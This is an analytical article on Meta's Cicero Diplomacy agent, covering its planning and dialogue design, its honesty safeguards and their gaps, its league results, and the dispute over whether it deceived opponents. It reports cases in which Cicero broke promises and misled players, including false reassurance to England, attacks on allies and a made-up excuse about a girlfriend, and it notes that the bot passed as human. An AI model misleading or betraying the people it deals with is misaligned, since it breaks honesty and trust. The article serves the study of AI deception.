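# Meta's Cicero and the dispute over whether it deceived its Diplomacy opponents

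## How Cicero planned its moves and wrote its messages

Cicero is a computer program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in free-form English. Meta's Fundamental AI Research group built it and announced it in November 2022, when Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* under the title *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning algorithm picks its moves and a language model writes its messages. In an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues reported that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Later readers of its games accused it of lying, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, repeats the charge that it "engaged in premeditated deception". The dispute is partly about particular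 messages in particular games and partly about what the program computed before it sent anything, which the published design describes in unusual detail.

### The rules that matter

In Diplomacy, seven players each run one European power, starting in 1901, on a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four are supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. On a normal turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders at the same time. An order tells an army or fleet to hold, move to a neighboring region, carry an army over water, or support another unit, including another player's. When two units contest a region, the one with more support usually gets it, and if support is equal, usually neither moves. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress and has to ask others for support.

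Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding. Meta AI notes in its summary of the rules that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". Attacking someone who thought you were an ally is common enough that players have a name for it, a "stab".

Most games end without an outright winner. In the technical supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and that each player's score was then proportional to the square of the number of supply centers they held. The seven scores add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or about 0.143. If six players finish with five centers each and the seventh with four, each of the six scores 25/166, or about 0.151. If one of the six had taken a center from another of the six and nothing else had changed, that player would have scored 36/168,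 or about 0.214. One center is therefore worth roughly 0.06 in that position.

### One turn, from prediction to message

Cicero learned about human play from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, totaling almost 13 million messages.

At the start of each turn, an imitation model, trained to predict what people did in the recorded games, used the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to estimate the probability of each set of orders a player might submit. Bakhtin and colleagues call these probabilities the anchor policy. Because the number of possible orders is enormous, the program kept only the 35 most likely sets for each player.

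According to Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), an agent that simply plays whatever a human would probably play is weak and easy to exploit. Brown and colleagues give an example in which Cicero plays England. The imitation model first gave about a 94% probability to shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium, though there was no such agreement, and the same model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In the recorded games, people thank each other for agreements that exist, and the model had learned this correlation without learning its cause.

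The planning step corrected for this. It ran separately for each pairing of Cicero with one of its six opponents, because conversations are private and France cannot react to what Italy and Austria said to each other. For each pair, the program ran 256 rounds. In each round, it drew a move for Cicero and one for the opponent, filled in the other five players' moves using a model that needed less computation, advanced the board by one step, and looked up the expected final scores. Moves that did well became more likely in the next round. The program then merged the six forecasts, allowing for other players also coordinating in conversations it could not see, and chose one move for Cicero.

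Cicero then formed an intent, which combined the move it had just chosen for itself with a planned move for the player it was about to message. To pick the recipient's move, the program considered moves that it forecast as likely and that people might plausibly discuss at that point in the conversation, and chose the one that would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then wrote several candidate messages based on the intent, the board and the dialogue so far. For example, if the intent had Cicero entering Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a request for that support.

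The candidate messages went through a series of filters. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and further checks screened for messages that contradicted the intent, messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, rude language and repetition. Cicero then sent one of the messages that passed. It recomputed its intents each time it sent or received a message, and when the messaging ended it submitted the move from the latest computation.

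An example from Bakhtin and colleagues shows that messages could change Cicero's plan a good deal by changing its calculation of its own advantage. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. If England agrees and asks France's fleet to back off, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw, and pulls the fleet back. If England answers with hostility, the fleet attacks. In a third version, England offers to withdraw if France gives up its positions in Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects that condition because it would leave France exposed, and moves only the fleet.

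### piKL, with numbers

The planning method is called piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It treats every player as pursuing two things at once, a high expected score and a way of playing close to what a human would do. Write π for a player's policy (the probabilities given to the available moves), τ for the anchor policy and u for the expected score given what the others do. Each player then maximizes

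U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same. The number λ, the anchor strength, sets the size of the penalty for departing from usual human play.

The method reaches a solution by repetition. In round t it computes, for each move a, the average score Q(a) that the move would have earned against the other players' policies so far, and forms a fresh estimate

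p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

after which it folds the estimate into a running average:

πₜ = ((t − 1)/t) · πₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · p

In an example with invented numbers, a player has two moves. The imitation model gives the usual move a probability of 0.9 and the unusual one 0.1, but the unusual move has the higher expected score, 0.16 against 0.10. If those values stay fixed, an anchor strength of 0.1 produces weights of 0.9 · e¹, about 2.45, for the usual move and 0.1 · e¹·⁶, about 0.50, for the unusual one. Scaled to add up to one, these become probabilities of about 83% and 17%. Lowering the anchor strength to 0.01 raises the exponents to 10 and 16, and the probabilities become about 2% and 98%. The two moves are equally likely at a strength of about 0.027. Brown and colleagues interpret the anchor strength, λ, as the gain in expected score at which the odds of choosing the better move rise by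 a factor of e, about 2.7.

Anchoring can also improve play. In a version of Diplomacy without talk, Jacob and colleagues found that planning with an anchor strength of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high. Even a very light anchor, with a strength of 0.001, led to higher scores and better predictions of human moves than planning with no anchor.

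When forecasting its opponents' moves, Cicero drew λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 to cover both players who stick closely to what the conversation suggests and players who do not. It raised these values in volatile positions and multiplied them by ten on the opening turn. For its own final move it used 0.003, close to the bottom of the range. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) had built the same asymmetry into an earlier agent for the game without talk, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. That agent modeled the other players as strongly anchored but played a weakly anchored policy itself. The asymmetry is awkward in a game with promises, because Cicero generally modeled other players as more guided by the conversation than it was itself.

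### Where honesty entered the design

The main safeguard was that when Cicero wrote a message, the half of the intent describing its own current move was the move it planned to play at that time. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". The planner also produced only one intended move, to keep Cicero's messages consistent with its actions.

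The safeguard works only if the language model has learned to write messages that match the intent, which was hard to teach from the training data. Game records contain players' messages and final orders, but not what the writers meant their readers to expect. Suppose a player promised support and then attacked. If the team had simply paired each message with the orders that followed, enough examples like this would have taught the model to lie by promising support when the intent was to attack.

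The team instead trained a separate model to label every message with the moves it implied. This model learned from what they call a "truthful" subset of the games. To select it, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. In an early commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2022) described this as looking in the later conversation for claims of dishonesty. The supplement's account differs slightly, because turns were scored on how likely a complaint was, not on whether anyone made one. A turn could therefore be removed even if nobody had complained, and an undetected lie could stay in.

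When labeling, the team also added a line from each player to the end of the conversation, saying they had entered their orders. This made the labeling model more likely to read the exchange as a settled deal. The team checked the labels against 194 hand-labeled messages. The basic model matched 77% of them. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised the figure to 87%, adding the lines raised it to 93%, and using the truthful subset raised it to 97%. The last gain amounts to about eight messages, and the check measures the accuracy of the labels, not the honesty of what Cicero later wrote. The language model itself still trained on the liars' messages, with labels that took their words at face value.

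Conditioning the dialogue model on Cicero's planned moves made its messages match the plan more often, but not always. Two expert players, both of whom co-wrote the *Science* paper, rated unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, against 83% for a model that was given the board but no intent. The experts had picked situations they found interesting, which may have been harder than average.

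The intent filter was meant to catch messages that contradicted Cicero's planned move. It compared the probability the imitation model gave that move before and after a candidate message was added to the conversation, and discarded the message if the probability fell by more than 0.005. A false reassurance should fail this test, since "I won't enter Burgundy" makes a move into Burgundy look less likely. To set the threshold, the team used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version had played against people. Annotators had found that 20 of these messages contradicted Cicero's intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%), but it also discarded 24% of the messages that were fine. The 65% rate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 cases, and it is if anything too high because the team chose the threshold using the same messages.

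### What the design left open

Cicero based each message on its plan at the time of writing, but the plan could change a minute later. Nothing in the published design required Cicero to tell other players when it did. The component that decided whether to send a message used the dialogue and the board, but had no access to the current intents. Extra rules prompted a message when the plan at the start of a turn involved cooperation, but no corresponding rule prompted one when Cicero had just dropped a promised move. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), who later ran their own games with Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, use the term "broken commitment" for a move that is promised in a message but missing from the final orders. They count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it alters what the listener believes, while granting that there may be no intent to deceive.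 Whether Cicero deceived anyone in such a case depends on whether deception is defined by its effect on the listener or by the speaker's intent.

Time limits widened the gap, because league games allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn and writing one message took 10 to 30 seconds. The team therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. The conversation machines worked independently, so a message from one opponent did not interrupt the machine writing to another. Brown and colleagues accept that this made messages "slightly stale" with respect to the other conversations. After a message from France had changed the orders, Cicero could still assure Germany of something based on the old plan. The assurance would be sincere only in the limited sense that the machine writing to Germany still had it in the plan.

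Cicero's promises about later turns had even less planning behind them. The intent included moves up to the next movement turn, but the planner chose only those for the current turn. A model that imitated human players filled in the rest based on those. Brown and colleagues justify this shortcut by saying that it saved time and that the future board was uncertain anyway. The shortcut gives both sides of the dispute some support. When Cicero offered help for next year, it had not calculated whether keeping the offer would be a good idea. But the planner also could not devise a scheme to reassure a neighbor in the spring in order to stab it in the fall. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the program reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over a whole game.

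Cicero based its messages on the moves it really planned, which risked revealing them, for example by telling an opponent which territory it was about to attack. A value-based filter was meant to prevent this by assessing how each message would affect the recipient's play in the current turn. For each of eight candidate messages, the program predicted how the recipient would play after reading it and calculated the expected score of Cicero's intended move against that play. If the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the program dropped the bottom three messages and picked at random among the others. The team tuned these thresholds so that the filter would step in about 15% of the time.

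Brown and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce rock beforehand, and write that good communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion about the information revealed". Discretion seems a fair word for leaving an attack unmentioned. However, the calculation did not account for truth. It favored messages that left the recipient playing in a way that suited Cicero, and an attacker usually benefits when the recipient expects no attack. The intent filter worked against this by removing messages that made the planned move look unlikely. Cicero could still send a friendly message about something else, which is not a lie but can still mislead.

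Then there is the final move. After all the talk, Cicero chose the action with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 · ln(anchor probability)

The anchor probability came from the imitation model, which took the conversation as input. A clear promise to make a certain move would normally raise that move's probability, so the second term slightly favored keeping the promise. Suppose that after the conversation the promised move has a probability of 0.9 and some other move 0.1. The term penalizes the promised move by about 0.0003 and the other by about 0.0069, a difference of about 0.0066 (0.003 · ln 9). Cicero breaks the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than that difference.

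The required gain is less than 5% of the average score of 0.143. On the imaginary final board above, one extra center was worth about 0.064, so raising the chance of ending the game with that center by about ten percentage points would be enough. Even with a firmer promise, at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the required gain is only about 0.014. Brown and colleagues make the same point more mildly, saying that the small weight made Cicero prefer consistency with the dialogue when several actions had similar predicted values. Even then, the penalty measured how unusual a move would be for a human player after such a conversation, which is different from measuring dishonesty because human players of Diplomacy break promises too.

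The expected score could reflect the harm of a ruined reputation only weakly. The model that estimated scores learned by reinforcement learning, in which the program played against copies of itself and adjusted to the results. Meta's team ran those games without dialogue because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. The score model's inputs were the board and recent orders, so they were identical whether or not an attack broke a promise.

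The lack of dialogue in that training also counts in Cicero's favor. The language model learned by imitating people and was never trained with a reward for winning, so a phrase that helped Cicero in one game, whether true or misleading, did not become more likely in the next. Cicero did select messages for advantage during play, when the planner chose what each message was about and the value-based filter rejected some wordings.

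## What Meta's league games and simulations measured

Cicero's design let it drop a promise for a small gain in expected score, and score was also the main thing Meta measured when it tested the finished program on people. Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net against 82 different people. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and each took less than two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

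### The scores

Because scores depended on the squares of the final center counts, a small lead in centers produced a large lead in score. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%. The runner-up, only two centers behind, scores 64/238, or 27%, and the player with three centers gets less than 4%.

Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, a little below the runner-up's in this example, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta announced on its project page that Cicero had scored more than double the average of the human players. That is correct but slightly flattering, because the seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so any gain for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that seven equal players would each get.

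Brown and colleagues list the average scores of all 83 competitors, and Cicero is 10th, in the top 12%. The "top 10%" in Meta's announcements excludes the 37 people who played only once, which leaves Cicero fourth of 46. Excluding them seems reasonable, since one lucky game can produce a very high average, and six of the nine people above Cicero had played a single game. Among the 19 competitors with five or more games, Cicero came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games.

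Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Participants could play up to six games and were ranked on their best three. This favored people who played often, and only six of the 21 participants played at least five games.

On December 8, 2022, Meta's team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league and that it included both newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments. In a thread edwardzachary785 started about the opponents' skill, one opponent, who reported finishing ahead of Cicero twice and behind it once, saw a wide range of skill but nobody Diplomacy players would rank among the game's best. This opponent also called the format "very new" and "very niche". The league therefore supports the claim that Cicero played better than most people who entered, but it did not test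 Cicero against the world's best players.

### What the format left out

Meta had first planned to use games with 24 hours per turn. Emily Dinan, one of the lead researchers, explained on Reddit that one such game can take months, so the team could not have collected enough of them. She added that people write longer messages in these games and would have more time to question the program about its mistakes.

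Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *On the Diplomacy AI*, argued that the fast format gave Cicero a large advantage. Five-minute turns leave a person very little time to think and keep up six conversations, while Cicero could give all six opponents detailed answers for the whole game. Mowshowitz did not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. This is more a forecast than a finding, because he judged Cicero's play largely from a video of one game in which a person faced six copies of it. Bakhtin and colleagues agree that longer negotiations would be harder for Cicero.

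The league's anonymity may matter more than its speed for the question of honesty. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, so someone Cicero had betrayed in one game could not recognize it in the next. Breaking a promise could hurt Cicero later in the same game, but it did not give Cicero a reputation that carried over to other games. The league therefore gave little information about how Cicero's style of play would do among people who meet repeatedly.

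### Whether the talking helped

Good tactics also win centers, and Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that Meta's results left it unclear whether Cicero succeeded through language or strategy. The obvious test would have been to enter a silent version in the same league, but Meta never tried this with human players. According to Dinan, a silent agent, or one whose messages were unrelated to its plans, would probably have frustrated people, who would then have refused to cooperate and soon recognized it as an AI.

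The best evidence from the league is a count of coordinated supports, cases where one player supported another's move and the other player made it. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero had computed at the start of each turn, before anyone had written a message, with the orders it finally submitted. The early orders would have produced 2.08 coordinated supports per game, and the final ones produced 2.60. Diplodocus, Meta's earlier agent for Diplomacy without talk, would have produced 1.58 in the same positions. The human players averaged 3.51.

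Conversation therefore improved Cicero's coordination, but only by about half a support in a game with 16 rounds of movement orders. Cicero supported other players about as often as people did, 6.9 times per game, but coordinated with them less well. The figures also do not separate the effect of the messages Cicero sent from the effect of those it received. If France announces a move and Cicero supports it, the count goes up even if Cicero's messages persuaded nobody.

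Meta also ran simulations in which one agent played against six copies of another. Each pairing had 280 games, with the single agent playing each of the seven powers 40 times. An agent no better than its opponents would average a score of 14.3%. The six opponents were copies of Cicero in some pairings and imitation agents in others. The imitation agents chose their moves and the subjects of their messages by predicting what a human would do, without any planning.

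| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, more talkative | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, silent | 13.7% | no result |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The talkative version, which used the same message timing as in the league, sent about four times as many messages as the standard one. In the middle column, Cicero's score fell by more than half when it sent no messages and rose by more than half when it sent extra ones, which at first sight is strong evidence that talking helped.

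Brown and colleagues found that, against imitation agents, an agent's score rose almost in step with the number of messages it sent, while their content had no visible effect. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well. The imitation agents had learned this pattern but not the reason for it, so they were friendly to any player who wrote to them a lot. Six copies of Cicero, which used planning to check whether cooperation would benefit them, were much harder to win over. Against them, the talkative version gained only 1.4 percentage points, with a stated margin of 1.2. The team concluded that games between programs are an unreliable way to judge changes in dialogue.

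This also limits what the simulations can show about honesty. Intents were the main device for keeping Cicero's messages in line with its plans, and removing them along with the filters did not lower its score. Opponents that respond to the number of messages rather than their content cannot punish a lie or reward a kept promise, so this result does not show that honesty was no help in winning. Copies of Cicero do respond to content, but they are less likely than many people to punish a lie. Dinan wrote that many people make bad strategic decisions for revenge, while Cicero takes the actions that are best for itself.

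One result from the simulations suggests that conversation matters between better players. A version of Cicero that neither wrote nor read messages scored 10.5% against six normal copies, clearly below the 14.3% expected of an equal player. Because this version lacked both abilities, the result does not show which one mattered.

### Playing without telling the opponents

Meta did not tell the league's players that one of their opponents was a program. The webDiplomacy site had a general notice that it took part in AI research and that certain game modes let users play against AI agents, but nobody told the players that this applied to their game.

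Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not disclosing that Cicero was a bot. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human when people were not looking for a bot, and they thought disclosure would make a fair evaluation harder. People behave differently toward programs, and in a game that depends on cooperation, players might favor a known bot or gang up on it. In Meta's earlier experiments with Diplomacy without talk, several players had said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

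Cicero seems to have passed as human. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that a player thought they were dealing with an AI. One player, chatting after a game, suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players did not realize that Cicero was an AI. This is fairly weak evidence of what people believed, because Meta does not report asking them, and a player with five minutes for six conversations may not bother to mention a doubt. The researchers suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed partly because players were short of time and partly because people sometimes make similar ones.

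After the experiments, Meta told all the players about Cicero, gave them ways to contact the researchers and asked for permission to publish their conversations. The games released with *diplomacy cicero*, Meta's public code for the program, include only conversations with players who agreed.

Hiding from players that Cicero was a program was more straightforwardly deceptive than anything in its negotiations, because the intention was human. Whether a program can intend to deceive doesn't matter here. The researchers expected players to take Cicero for a person, arranged the trial to make this happen, and reported it as a success when it did.

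In defense of the pretense, only a few evenings of a board game were at stake, and the players learned the truth afterward. If they had singled out the bot for attack, the scores would have reflected their hostility to bots as well as Cicero's skill. The team also set some limits on the pretense. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, wrote on Reddit that they had considered having a person chat on Cicero's behalf after games, but that every such solution "felt like we'd be faking it". A filter blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", that tended to appear when the language model made up a personal life. It was meant to keep the dialogue on topic, but it also reduced false claims to be human, though Cicero did once mention a girlfriend.

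However, people who accept that others may lie about their moves in Diplomacy do not necessarily accept being misled about who is playing. A notice that certain modes include AI agents may even lead readers to assume that the other modes do not. Meta asked for consent after the games, when the players had already given their time, and the request concerned publication. Its second reason for secrecy also partly weakens its case, because if players would have acted differently had they known, the information mattered to them. Elsewhere in their supplement, Brown and colleagues mention requiring bots to be disclosed in commercial and political settings as one protection against manipulation.

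Meta could have announced that a bot would play in some league games without saying which ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games in which the players knew that bots were present. Some players would have tried to identify Cicero and might have attacked humans they mistook for it, making the comparison less precise. But players could have decided beforehand whether to take part, which seems worth some loss of precision in a study of a game.

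Hiding that Cicero was a program probably helped its score too. Diplomacy players hesitate to betray an ally partly because they fear the victim will spend the rest of the game on revenge. Mowshowitz argues that Cicero's opponents, thinking it was human, had to allow for this, so the program benefited from their caution without using its own moves for revenge. In the video he analyzed, a person who knew the other six players were bots improved his position considerably once he started to exploit how little they retaliated. One game isn't enough to tell how large the effect was in the league.

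### No count of lies

In the Reddit session, Alexander Miller of Meta's team wrote that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. He said Cicero sometimes failed to follow through because it changed its mind, but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Goff said any lies were accidental, because the team could see that Cicero meant what it wrote at the time and changed its plan afterward.

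Goff's remark suggests that the team could have counted Cicero's lies by comparing its messages with its plans at the time. With the final orders, they could also have counted broken promises. For the 40 league games, Meta reported how much Cicero won and whether people noticed that it was a program, but not how many of its 5,277 messages were false when sent or how often it promised one move and ordered another. The closest published figures come from the experts' ratings of sample messages and the annotated games of an early version, both outside the league.

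## What the game transcripts show about lying and betrayal

Meta released records of Cicero's league games, so outside readers could compare what the program told different players. Park, Goldstein and colleagues made this comparison in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people. They concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar", and later overviews repeat their charge of "premeditated deception". The journal *Patterns* published a version of the paper on May 10, 2024, with the same definition of deception in its abstract.

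### What Meta had claimed

In their *Science* paper, Brown and colleagues described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". In the next paragraph, they acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans". The word "largely" makes the description a claim about frequency, but they gave no number.

Mike Lewis, another of the paper's lead researchers, wrote on Twitter that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". He meant that its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time, and added that it sometimes changed its plans. In the Reddit session by MetaAI_Official, Andrew Goff similarly argued that any lies were accidental, because "you could see when it sent messages it meant them". Meta also advertised Cicero's "use of honesty" as a strength on its project page.

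Lewis and Goff were both talking about the moment when Cicero sent a message, and neither said that it would stick with an ally. Park and colleagues read Lewis more broadly, as saying that Cicero would not attack its allies, and on that reading any stab proves Lewis wrong. They write that an honest commitment has to be sincere when the speaker makes it, and that the speaker then has to keep it. Meta's researchers claimed only that Cicero's commitments were sincere when it made them.

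Park told the Missoula Current, a local news site, that it seemed "very suspicious" for a program to place in the top 10% while being largely honest, since backstabbing is an important part of Diplomacy. His suspicion was a good reason to check the transcripts, but it is weak evidence by itself because Meta's team held that the best players rarely lie.

### The four episodes

Two of the examples come from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, the region off England's east coast. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues describe the promise to England as a commitment Cicero "never intended to keep".

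In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, a set of regions that neither side would enter. Soon afterward it proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues call this betrayal.

While playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite having a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. When asked why, it answered that "to be honest" it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Cicero.

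In the last example, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes in the middle of a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan of Meta's own team had made this exchange public in 2022.

These episodes show that Cicero misled some players, but they can't refute the claim that it was "largely honest". Park and colleagues report finding numerous examples and describe four, which they picked from thousands of messages because they looked deceptive. To support their statements that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" and showed "a clear pattern" of breaking commitments, they would need to count how often it did so, and preferably compare it with the people in the same games. They also write that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, where it finished with more than twice as many territories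 as the runner-up. It may have, but a single result doesn't show how Cicero would have done by keeping its word.

The records also leave out conversations with players who did not consent to publication. A reader may therefore see a promise to one player and miss the conversation that led Cicero to break it.

### Testing the change-of-mind defense

The defense is strongest for the demilitarized zone and the attack on Russia, because in both cases the agreement came before the hostile move. Cicero recomputed its plan with every message, or about 18 times per round of negotiation at the league's average rate, and any recalculation could have turned an ally into a target.

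Even so, "changed its mind" is a generous description, because Cicero had no earlier decision to reverse. Agreements of this kind normally cover several turns, but Cicero planned only the current one. When it agreed to leave Russia alone in future years, it had not decided whether to attack Russia in those years.

The North Sea episode is harder to explain. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot account for it, because Cicero allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. Whether they are right depends partly on which turn the promise covered. Because orders are simultaneous, France could defend England in a given turn only by ordering a supporting move before it saw any invasion. If Cicero meant a later turn, it had no plan behind the promise, just as it had none behind the non-aggression agreement with Russia.

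Suppose instead that the promise was about the current turn. Cicero planned only one set of orders at a time, and a set that helped Germany into the North Sea could not also support England there. Under the published design, Cicero could have promised both in two main ways.

One possible explanation is that Cicero's plan changed twice. A message from England could have made supporting England look better, and a later message from Germany could have reversed that. Park and colleagues are therefore too quick to rule out replanning, since the order of events excludes only a single change of mind. Two changes that lead back to the original plan are possible but less likely, and the defense looks weak if it often depends on them.

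The other possibility is that Cicero's message contradicted its plan and the intent filter, which was far from perfect in Meta's own test, failed to catch it. Brown and colleagues also note that when Cicero planned something hostile, the intent it passed to the language model was sometimes unlike anything in the training data, because people rarely tell their victims honestly what is coming. The model could then easily fall back on the friendly messages that people usually send. In that case, England would have received a promise that was false when Cicero sent it. Goff could still call this an accident, but could not say that Cicero meant the promise.

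How accidental any deception was depends on the value-based filter, which scored messages by their expected effect on the recipient's play. Brown and colleagues write in the supplement that they designed this calculation so that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". They also assumed that the recipient would not know Cicero's planned move. If Cicero was about to help attack the North Sea, a message that left England feeling safe would tend to score well. The choice of topic had a similar effect, because the plausible move by an intended victim that would help Cicero most could well be one that left the victim exposed.

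This is the best support for Park and colleagues in the published design. Cicero could mislead England without a plan spanning several messages, because each message could separately favor the attack. The filter's effect was weak, though, because it seldom removed any messages, and when it did, it removed only the worst few candidates.

Some evidence also suggests that useful lies were uncommon. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the messages from five games between copies of Cicero, and Brown and colleagues report no case where the contradiction filter had blocked an inconsistency that would have helped the program. If the language model had often produced profitable lies, some should have turned up among the blocked messages. But five games is a small sample, and Cicero may reply differently to people than to copies of itself.

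Cicero's remark to Germany about what England believed sounds like a confession, but the language model could have written it without having planned the exchange with England. It received all of Cicero's conversations as input when it wrote to any one player, and it had learned from millions of messages by human players, who write such remarks when they plot together. The earlier plotting with Germany should also have been part of the input when Cicero wrote its promise to England.

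A record of Cicero's intent at each message would settle most of this. Goff's remark implies that the team could look at such information while Cicero was playing, but Goff was speaking generally, not about game 438141. The instructions in ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of Meta's code release, list game data and visualizations but do not mention logged intents. Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone. It is therefore unproven whether Cicero meant its promise to England when making it.

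### The girlfriend and the explanation to Russia

The excuse about the girlfriend is the clearest falsehood of the four, but it is also the weakest evidence of strategy. The language model had learned to invent a personal life from people's chat in the training games, and Meta used a list of blocked phrases to try to curb this. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. It plausibly had that effect, but it is doubtful that Cicero made the excuse for that reason, since the planner handled only moves on the board and could not represent a phone call.

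Cicero's answer to Russia describes an attack made out of fear of being attacked. That isn't an admission of deceiving anyone, though Park and colleagues write that Cicero "explained its deception". The explanation may also be inaccurate. Brown and colleagues list explaining the reasoning behind a complex set of actions as a common weakness of the language model, and they trained one of the message filters specifically to catch bad justifications.

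The risk of a Russian attack may have factored into Cicero's decision. When forecasting another player's moves, the planner considered whether that player would gain by departing from what the conversation suggested, so it could have predicted a stab. But Cicero's statement that it expected a stab is weak evidence that the planner predicted one. Diplomacy players often say "I thought you were about to stab me" after attacking a friend, so a language model trained on human games would produce such a statement whether or not the planner had made that forecast.

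### Whether Cicero learned to deceive

Park and colleagues use Cicero to support a wider argument that AI systems have "learned how to deceive humans", and they group it with programs that learned to win games by reinforcement learning. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, did learn to deceive. It sends troops somewhere as a distraction, and in training a feint that led to a win became more likely in later games.

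Cicero's reinforcement learning didn't include dialogue, so it could teach the program that an undefended neighbor is worth attacking, but not which words would persuade a neighbor to leave a border undefended. Cicero "learned to deceive" in the sense that it picked up deceptive language from people, but its training didn't reward deception.

Park and colleagues also get one of Meta's safeguards wrong. They write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Meta used that subset to train only the intent-labeling model, not the model that wrote Cicero's messages. The error makes the safeguard look stronger than it was, and the result more surprising. Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to build honest ones, but deception is less unexpected from a language model that had liars' messages in its training data.

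The Washington Times (2024) reported that Cicero becomes better at deception the more it is used, and quoted Park calling it "a master of deception". The published design does not support the claim that Cicero improves with use. The supplement describes a finalized agent entering the league and mentions no further training on the games it played there.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a paper about how deception arises between agents that model each other, makes the more modest claim that Cicero is an example of a program that comes to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. The value-based filter can fairly be described as hiding information. But it is doubtful that Cicero did so without an explicit model of its opponent, because the filter relied on an explicit prediction of how the other player would move after reading the message.

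### What should count as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They chose this wording so that nobody has to decide whether an AI system has beliefs or goals. For judging risk, they ask whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human being. The definitions in use class the four episodes differently:

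| Episode | Lie (known to be false, meant to mislead) | Broken commitment (promised move missing from the orders) | Deception in the behavioral sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to defend England in the North Sea | Possible, if the attack was already planned | Yes, if it covered that turn and Cicero ordered no support | Yes, if part of a pattern |
| Demilitarized zone with England | No sign of one | Yes, if Cicero's units went in | Yes, if part of a pattern |
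| Non-aggression agreement with Russia | No sign of one | Yes, if a promise not to attack counts as a promised move | Yes, if part of a pattern |
| Phone call with a girlfriend | False, but with no known aim | No, there was no promise | Only if imitating people counts as an aim |

Park and colleagues count imitating text as an aim other than truth, so Cicero's claim about a girlfriend can qualify as deception. This makes their definition very broad, because a language model that repeats a common mistake would also be deceiving its readers.

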